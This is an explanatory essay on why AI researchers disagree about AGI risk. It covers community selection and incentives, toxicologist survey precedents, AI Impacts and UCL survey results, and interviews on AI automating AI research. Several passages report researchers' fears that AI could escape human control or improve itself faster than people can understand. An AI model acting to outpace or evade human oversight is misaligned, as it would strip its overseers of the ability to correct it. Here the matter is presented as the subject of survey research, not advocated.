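# How research communities shape expert views of AGI risk

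## How a community can shape an expert's judgement of risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The researchers who know the technology best disagree sharply about what would happen if it were built. Some expect enormous gains in science and wealth, while others see a real chance of human extinction. Technical knowledge is a weak predictor of which view a researcher holds. Where researchers work and whom they talk to are often better predictors. This could be because communities produce their members' beliefs, or because they mostly attract people who already hold them.

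Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have closely matched expertise but disagree about the risk from AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, and LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto. In May 2023 Hinton left Google over his fears about AI and signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed such fears, arguing that engineers would build these systems gradually and could design them to stay under control. Their training does not explain the difference, and Hinton does not think anything technical does either. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

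The disagreement matters outside the field because governments rely on expert opinion. Less than two weeks after the 2023 statement, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it as a declaration by "scientists and experts," as though they all agreed.

### What the experts are disagreeing about

Experts disagree about AGI risk partly because they mean different things by "AGI". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI and finds that they rest on incompatible assumptions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Another influential framework rejects economic value as the only measure and excludes physical tasks. A test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. A system could easily pass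 one of these and fail another. The paper argues that no neutral definition is available, because "intelligence" both describes behaviour and praises it, so choosing which tasks count also means choosing what to value. It lists LeCun among the sceptics of AGI, which suggests that he and Hinton disagree partly about what is coming, and not only about how dangerous it would be.

P(doom) is popular shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). It combines two judgements into one number, how likely AGI is to arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Suppose one researcher is certain that AGI will arrive and thinks it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A colleague thinks AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does.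 Both have a p(doom) of 10%, even though they disagree on both judgements.

Framing means presenting the same prospect mainly as an opportunity, a threat or an ordinary technology. The frame shapes which questions people ask next. People who see AGI as an opportunity tend to ask how to get it sooner and spread it widely. Those who see it as a threat tend to ask how to control it or whether to build it at all, and those who see it as an ordinary technology ask about jobs, liability and product standards. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that whoever defines a risk largely determines the solution.

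The labels "builder" and "doomer" go with the framings. A builder sees developing AI quickly as good or necessary, and people often use the word for themselves. "Doomer" is a usually hostile term for someone who thinks AI may well cause extinction or a similar disaster. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides the pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists".

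### Five explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a survey finds that people at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) expect AGI much sooner than professors do. At least five things could produce that result, alone or together.

Members of a community may share a view of risk through selection, because people who already hold the view join the community where it is common. Someone who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to apply to a company whose purpose is to build it. Social influence on belief works after people arrive. They hear the local arguments every day from colleagues they respect, and eventually stop noticing the assumptions that everyone shares. Social pressure may also keep doubters quiet without changing their minds, which makes the group look more united than it is. Incentives also play a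 part, since some conclusions are better than others for an expert's salary, shares, grants and reputation. Finally, members of different communities may see different evidence in their work. A lab employee may have spent months with a model that the public has never used, while a researcher who studies wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition has seen harms from AI that the lab employee has not.

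| Explanation | An observation that would single it out |
| --- | --- |
| Selection | Newcomers already hold the group's view on their first day, and the same people's views move little afterwards |
| Social influence on belief | The same people's private views drift towards the group's after they join, more so with more contact, and no new evidence accounts for it |
| Social pressure on speech | Anonymous answers differ from public ones, or people start talking differently soon after they leave |
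| Incentives | Views shift when someone's stake changes (a grant ends, shares are sold) while colleagues and information stay the same |
| Different evidence | Outsiders who get to examine the same material, away from the group, move towards the insiders' view |

In practice, influence and evidence are the hardest pair to separate, because both begin on the day a person joins and a good argument from a colleague is partly both. Incentives are difficult for a different reason. Money can change what a person believes, change only what they are willing to say in public, or determine who takes the job in the first place. A finding that money matters would not show which of these had happened.

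### How far selection can go alone

In an invented group of 1,000 graduates with the same training, 300 expect AGI soon. Of those 300, 40% (120 people) join AI labs, compared with 5% (35 people) of the other 700. Of the 155 graduates now at the labs, 77% expect AGI soon, compared with 21% (180 people) of the 845 who went elsewhere. The two groups differ by 56 percentage points, although nobody changed their mind.

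The calculation is shorter with odds. In the whole class, the odds of being a believer are 300 to 700, or 0.43. Believers are eight times as likely as the rest to join a lab, so the odds inside the labs are 0.43 × 8, or about 3.4, which means 77% of the people there are believers. For a given class, that percentage depends only on the ratio of the two joining rates. If 8% of believers and 1% of the others had joined, the labs would be far smaller, but 77% of their members would still be believers.

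Departures can make selection look like persuasion. If 12 of the 120 believers and 21 of the 35 doubters leave the labs over the next few years, the share of believers rises from 77% to 89% (108 of 122 people) without anyone changing their mind. Someone who surveyed the labs at both dates might reasonably conclude that lab life convinces people. They would have to follow the same individuals to discover that departures caused the rise.

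Now suppose influence alone explains why belief is more common in the labs. The labs hire 155 graduates at random, about 47 of whom expect AGI soon, and colleagues then persuade 73 of the others. Believers again make up 77% of those hired. Outside the labs, the share of believers stays at the original 30%, whereas selection had lowered it to 21%, and the whole class now contains about 373 believers, up from 300. Anyone who knows what the class believed at graduation can therefore tell selection from influence, but a survey that reaches people only once, after they have taken their jobs, doesn't provide that information.

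### Toxicologists and nuclear waste

Evidence linking experts' judgements to their employers is older than the AGI debate. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the public and toxicologists, the scientists who assess whether chemicals harm people. A shortened account by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Neil and Kraus are the same person) put the expert sample at 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. It described an "affiliation bias", in which toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the survey in Canada, writing to every member of the Canadian society, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) did the same in Britain.

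All three questionnaires included the statement that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the share of each group that agreed.

| Survey | Replies | Industry | Universities | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1988 | 170 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 of 490 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
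| Britain, 1994 | 312 of 857 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry comes lowest in every survey, but the gap is much smaller after the American one. The Canadian groups contained only 37 to 60 people each, and by a rough calculation, chance could explain a difference of 16 points between groups of that size. It could also explain the British difference of about 10 points. In both countries, fewer than four in ten members replied. The result still deserves attention because it recurs and because it depends on the word "cancer".

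The toxicologists also judged a broader statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's. Industry scientists were about as likely as academics to agree in Canada (68.2% against 71.7%) and more likely to agree in Britain (51.7% against 36.9%). When the statement specified that the animal test had found cancer, agreement fell by 22 points among British industry toxicologists but barely changed among British academics. In Canada it fell by 26 points in industry and 13 in universities.

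That is roughly what one would expect if commercial interests influence scientific judgement, but industry scientists may also have seen more of the problems with animal studies through testing products. These studies often use very high doses, which can injure tissue and produce tumours that a normal exposure would not, and 85.5% of all the British respondents agreed that the studies overestimate human risk for this sort of reason. Slovic and colleagues warned that the academic and industry scientists in the Canadian data differed in more than their employer. Academics did more research and less risk assessment, and industry scientists had more experience of product testing. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of the academic respondents and 22.9% of those in industry, and women in these surveys rated most hazards as riskier than men did. Selection, incentives and different evidence all remain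 possible explanations.

Respondents also disagreed when they were all given the same evidence. The Canadian and British questionnaires included a summary table from a two-year American study of an unnamed chemical in male and female mice and rats, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each of the four groups. Eight people in each country matched the official panel's verdict on all four. Canadians who saw strong evidence of cancer there also tended to rate nuclear power plants as a high risk to society. The relationship was modest, but nuclear power has no bearing on tumours in rodents, so a general attitude to hazards seems to have influenced how they read the data, which is a reason to take Hinton's remark about mood more seriously.

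Differences in perceived risk between employers can reflect discipline, because different employers hire from different fields. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) addressed this problem in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, using the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories.

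The respondents appear to be the same 1,011 people who answered the postal survey in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues. That survey went to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, and about two thirds replied. Both states had extensive federal nuclear facilities, and Sandia, one of the national laboratories, funded the work. A federal scientist there might have depended on the nuclear programme for a salary, known from daily work how the waste was stored, or taken the job because nuclear work had never seemed frightening. Allowing for field of research removes one rival explanation, but not these three.

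Politics seems a weaker explanation for experts' judgements of risk. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important predictor of the perceived risk of nuclear waste among state legislators but not among scientists. Slovic thinks worldviews and values do influence scientists' judgements, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Both may be right, since nuclear waste was a fairly mature subject by 1990, far more settled than AGI is now.

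### Doubt and distance from the work

The sociologist MacKenzie, who had earlier studied the people who designed and used missile guidance systems, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that uncertainty about a technology follows a curve that dips at a middle distance from it. He called it an oversimplification to say that confidence rises as people get closer. Those who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they know where the awkward assumptions lie. Uncertainty is lowest a step further out, among people who use the technology or are committed to the programme without doing the technical work themselves. It is highest among people who are alienated from the institutions involved or committed to a rival technology. Collins and Pinch similarly observed in *The Golem at Large* that more direct experience of a scientific controversy often leaves a person less sure who is right.

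In a 2005 study of climate modelling, Myanna Lahsen objected that the curve is too favourable to producers. She observed and interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer, since many groups build parts of the same model.

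Both difficulties also apply to AI. A frontier model has thousands of contributors, few of whom understand all of it, and working closely on today's models does not make an engineer close to AGI. Fisher and Severini cite the philosophical point that even detailed knowledge of current systems cannot settle what a future AGI would be like. Confidence that a missile will hit its target is also confidence that the technology works, whereas many people fear AGI because they expect it to work. MacKenzie's curve may therefore help predict who feels sure, but not whether they will be sure of a good outcome or a disaster.

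### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so, and this belief is true despite its social origin. Rejecting a claim because of how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy, which is common in the AGI debate. Andreessen suspects some pessimists of wanting regulation that would protect their companies from competitors. Fisher and Severini pair this with the charge by two critics of the industry, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, that techno-optimism rests less on science than on a political ideology. Even if either accusation were entirely accurate, AGI would be no more or less dangerous.

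The origin of an expert's belief matters when other people use the belief as evidence. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the expert would be to voice it if it were true than if it were false. If an expert would warn of a danger 80% of the time when it was real and 20% of the time when it was not, a listener who had put the danger at 10% should move to about 31% on hearing the warning. If the expert belonged to a community where warnings were expected, and those figures were 80% and 70%, the same warning should move the listener only to about 11%. The danger may still be real, but the warning is weak evidence of it. Reassurance from a community that expects reassurance should be discounted in the same way.

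Shared influence also makes the combined judgement of a group of experts less informative. If *n* people make equally good estimates whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of 120 lab researchers would be about as informative as that of five independent people.

Selection causes a different problem. The 120 believers in the invented labs had made up their minds before they met, so joining a lab did not make their individual judgements less reliable. But it would be wrong to quote the labs' 77% as the opinion of the profession, because the figure for the whole class was 30%.

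Knowing where a belief came from can also be a reason to give it more weight. An expert who has examined something that others have not is worth hearing, provided they were persuaded by the evidence and not by the people around them. So is an expert whose conclusion goes against their own interests. In the American survey, 22% of industry toxicologists agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will very likely cause it in people, and a regulator would have had good reason to listen to them closely.

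## What thousands of AI researchers say, and how the question changes the answer

Two teams have run surveys broad enough to show what AI researchers across the profession think, rather than those at one lab, but they asked very different questions. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. In the 2024 survey, only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk when they had to say what worried them most. These results can both be true of the same people, because someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about something else.

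### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the 2023 survey, the team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Its emails reached 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) took part. The 2022 survey went to half the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 replied.

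The team tried to keep strong opinions from affecting who answered. It described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and paid respondents $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) and a Czech news report. About a tenth of those contacted responded.

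Many of the questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. The combined 2023 forecast gave it a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the nearly 70-year gap probably comes from the wording. The second group had also just thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off.

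The format of the question also affected the answer. Researchers asked to name the year matching a given probability put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A single date from these surveys therefore partly reflects how the question was asked.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

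Each respondent in 2023 received one of three questions about extinction at random. Those who got the general version estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The second version covered only catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI. The third was the general version with a 100-year limit. Almost everyone also answered a separate question about five possible outcomes, and the table includes its "extremely bad" category.

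| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or similar, from any AI advance | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

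The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Loss of control is one of several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine, but the effect is smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. In this case 47% did so for catastrophe overall and 51% for loss of control, a difference that could be due to chance.

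SMARTmania gives a 2024 median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment. The median appears to have doubled since 2023. The 2024 figures come from 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents, so they probably combine several wordings of the question. Across the three wordings used in 2023, about 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more. If another 4% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the 2023 median would also have been 10%. Researchers may well have become more pessimistic by the end of 2024, but a small shift would be enough to produce the new median.

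The mean is also higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean for the general wording as 16.2%. It also reports how people at a Harvard University event answered almost the same question before the event began. Their median answer fell in the range of 40% to 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. Still, the most likely main reason for the higher answers is that people chose to attend. None of the wording changes that AI Impacts tested on researchers moved the median nearly as much.

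Probabilities this small are also hard to express. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that a researcher who writes 5% means something far smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), she argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to use a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers that were similar to the others' or slightly higher.

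### Dividing 100% between five outcomes

A question about extinction asks respondents to consider only a disaster, so AI Impacts also asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

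In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Nearly two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes. A researcher who gives good outcomes a 70% chance and extinction a 10% chance counts as a net optimist here, though many people would call them a doomer.

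The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question. One would expect the reverse, since the five-outcome question assumes that very advanced AI will exist, while a respondent to the extinction question could answer 0% because they think it never will. The likely explanation is that respondents to the five-outcome question had to divide 100% among the outcomes, so every point they gave to disaster had to come from another outcome. The extinction question didn't require this trade-off. The five-outcome question is therefore the better guide to how researchers weigh disaster against the other outcomes, although it doesn't measure how likely they think such AI is.

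The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three years. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier over the same period.

These probabilities differ from the share of people who expect a disaster. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers, a much smaller group. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the results, says that 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly or very good effect on humanity in the long run and 9.7% expected an extremely bad one. That 9.7% is the share of respondents, about one in ten, who expect the worst. The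 similar 9% from 2023 is an average of the probabilities given by thousands of people, most of whom expect things to go well and give the worst case a small chance.

### An open question about worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to avoid suggesting any particular danger. It included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between 2020 and early 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from researchers in 92 countries, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations.

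The researchers wrote 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people, fewer than the 5.1% who were worried about hype.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided the categories. They counted an answer about rogue AI and human extinction as existential risk, but put one about trusting AI with important decisions without knowing whether it shares human interests under "alignment and control", which had 4.0%. Another 1.0% worried about humans losing their agency to AI. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, still a small minority. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also notes the larger group worried about control in *Are AI researchers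 concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025), and says that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

One should expect a low figure even if most researchers think extinction is a real possibility, because the open question records only each researcher's greatest worry. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious harm from misinformation at 90%, they might all reasonably name misinformation, since it is almost certain and already under way. Existential risk would then score zero, even though the group's median probability of extinction was 5%.

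The AI Impacts data support this reading. In its 2023 survey, which is well known for its extinction figures, AI Impacts also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Fewer respondents were extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. Asking about concern therefore produced an order of priorities much like UCL's.

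Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), finds it inconsistent to give AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction and not be extremely concerned about it. That is hard to dispute as a rule for ranking dangers, but people don't usually worry in proportion to probability multiplied by harm. The question about concern covered only the next thirty years, so it excluded later catastrophes. Some respondents may also not have taken their own 10% very seriously.

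O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data support the first claim better than the second. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team did not ask most of the respondents who wrote about misuse or misinformation how likely they thought extinction was.

### Complaints about the questions and the funders

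Critics of AI Impacts argue that its questions and its funders push the results towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) collected several of their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective and objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction but included no explanation of how it would happen.

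Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the five-outcome question, but the extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their medians are no lower. Van Erven is right that the general extinction question gives no mechanism, but the version that specifies loss of control drew slightly higher answers, so leaving out the mechanism does not seem to have inflated the figures. A harder problem is that asking about extinction at all treats it as worth asking about. Grace told Scientific American that researchers' views on the subject deserve at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

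Critics of the survey's funding point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and time to do the most good and has come to treat AI as a major threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to the movement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both helped pay for the survey. Grace defends AI Impacts by writing that money for this work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, to reduce bias in who answers. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing a bias and then reintroduce it out of obligation to the funders.

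That answers a charge of rigging the results, but funders can still shape research by choosing which questions get surveyed. The UCL team also had a starting point. In its paper, it criticises AI safety research for putting speculative risks first and presents the 3% as a "corrective". Neither team made up its numbers, but each asked a question that suited its view of what matters.

The people who replied may also be unrepresentative, since 85% of those contacted in 2023 did not respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that surveys like this attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also complained that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that a few people refuse because they dislike how others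 use the results.

Worried researchers would have to be far more likely to reply than others for the survey to greatly overstate their share of the profession. Suppose 47% of all respondents would have given at least a 10% chance of extinction, as in the group that saw the general wording. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up roughly 31% of the profession. For their true share to be only 10%, about 71% of them would have had to reply, compared with 9% of everyone else. A gap that wide is hard to believe because the invitation did not mention risk.

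Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have answered out of fear of extinction, and their median was also 5%. But researchers who have hardly thought about a question can only guess, which makes the 5% a weak measure of danger. This supports Dietterich, who doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. Grace calls the forecasts rough and unreliable, and thinks their main value is in disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

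In 2019 a different team, Zhang and colleagues, asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%. That is lower than the 5% AI Impacts found before and after, but the difference is small compared with the gap between AI researchers and the Harvard audience.

### Employers, regions and gender

The toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their academic colleagues did. This pattern is weaker among AI researchers. In the UCL survey, those in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). None of them mentioned the environment, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations.

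However, researchers' employers made almost no difference to their answers on existential risk. Karanam reports that about 3% of those in both academia and industry named it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in both sectors gave a median estimate of at least 5%. These results weaken any simple claim that working for a company makes people play down the dangers of AI. They don't show whether the claim is true of frontier labs, because "industry" includes everyone who uses machine learning at a bank or a car maker, and such a large category could hide different views at the few labs trying to build AGI.

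Belief in AGI separated researchers much more clearly. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Yet the first group was also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI seems to heighten both hopes and fears, so something else must determine which are stronger.

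Answers also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those with degrees from North America. In 2023 they also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Researchers with Asian degrees were less likely than average to reply, so a representative survey would probably have produced slightly more worried results. All these people publish at the same conferences, which suggests that a shared professional community does not erase earlier differences. But many of those who studied in Asia may still live and work there, so the difference could come from their present colleagues as easily as from their education.

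Women made up around a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 and replied at about two thirds of the overall rate. On average they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. That differs from the surveys of toxicologists, where women rated most hazards as riskier than men did. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry, and women also felt more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. So the women in these surveys differed from the men in what they worried about, not just in how much.

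### Experts and the public

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public, but the two groups agree more about what could go wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. They found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the survey of researchers was global and the survey of the public was British, though the British researchers held much the same views as the rest.

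Similarly, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in the United States found that the 1,013 AI experts it polled were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

Experts were more optimistic than the public, but many still thought the risks were high. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists, and a separate sample of the public, by how they rated risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. This fits the five-outcome results, in which many researchers gave weight to both extremes. Asking experts to choose between "opportunity" and "threat" is therefore a poor way to sort them, because the largest group sees both.

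### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A researcher who wrongly thinks all their colleagues dismiss a danger may keep quiet about it. The direct way to detect this mistake is to ask people for their own view and their guess about everyone else's, then compare the guesses with the real totals.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, asked people who work on language technology for their own views and for their guesses about their colleagues' views. Respondents misjudged their field on a range of issues. For example, they greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that making existing systems larger could solve practical problems. 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, so the totals used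 to check the guesses may themselves be some way off.

Grace and colleagues asked a related question in 2023, when they surveyed 671 respondents on the extent to which people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Yet 58% of all respondents in that survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Unless the two groups hardly overlap, some researchers attribute other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding while having a fairly serious concern of their own.

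More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its panel of AI experts. It asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), presented as the chance that rapid progress would happen.

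A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a share of panellists is not a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something else. Another might see a 23% chance that the entire panel will choose "rapid". Both would answer 23%. If the panel does vote in 2030, the institute will be able to check how well these experts predicted one another's choices.

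## Company researchers and academics on AI that automates AI research

The large surveys did not separate frontier labs from the rest of industry. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed people at the labs and at universities about AI that does AI research. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often saw major obstacles. We can now compare their answers with a year of evidence, which is unusual for a dispute about AGI.

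### The interviews

The team interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers it invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven had written papers that came up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". The team found another eight through workshops at the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, and the remaining ten through personal networks. Earlier participants had recommended some of these ten when the interviewers asked for researchers who had thought hard about the subject or might disagree. Others were contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme in Berkeley that trains AI safety researchers and funded the study.

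Seven participants worked at frontier labs (defined in this study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four others used to work at one. Nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students). The other five were two researchers at large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits.

The interviewers had 14 core questions. They began with how AI would speed up AI research and whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Then they asked whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use, and how colleagues talked about the subject. The last questions covered risks and possible limits, including a treaty against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously.

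When the term "intelligence explosion" first came up, participants heard it defined as a process in which AI develops more advanced AI, which then develops still more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially. Under this definition, the process eventually sustains itself and people are no longer necessary. The definition of automated AI research was much broader, covering any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. A participant could therefore expect automated research without expecting an intelligence explosion.

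### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the route

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants in 18 interviews described it as a risk that would amplify all the others, and in 17 they feared AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

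Seventeen also expected roughly the same sequence of events. Models would first become very good at programming, then handle parts of a research project while people directed it, and eventually run whole projects alone. Lab researchers tended to think steady improvement of existing methods would be enough, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

Participants brought up limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student still expected AI to find significantly better ways of training models within a year or two.

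Employers did not determine everyone's view. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, because much of it amounts to a huge search through possible settings with feedback on the results. One lab researcher disliked the "all or nothing" picture of an explosion and expected gradual change. The four people who had left labs held mixed views.

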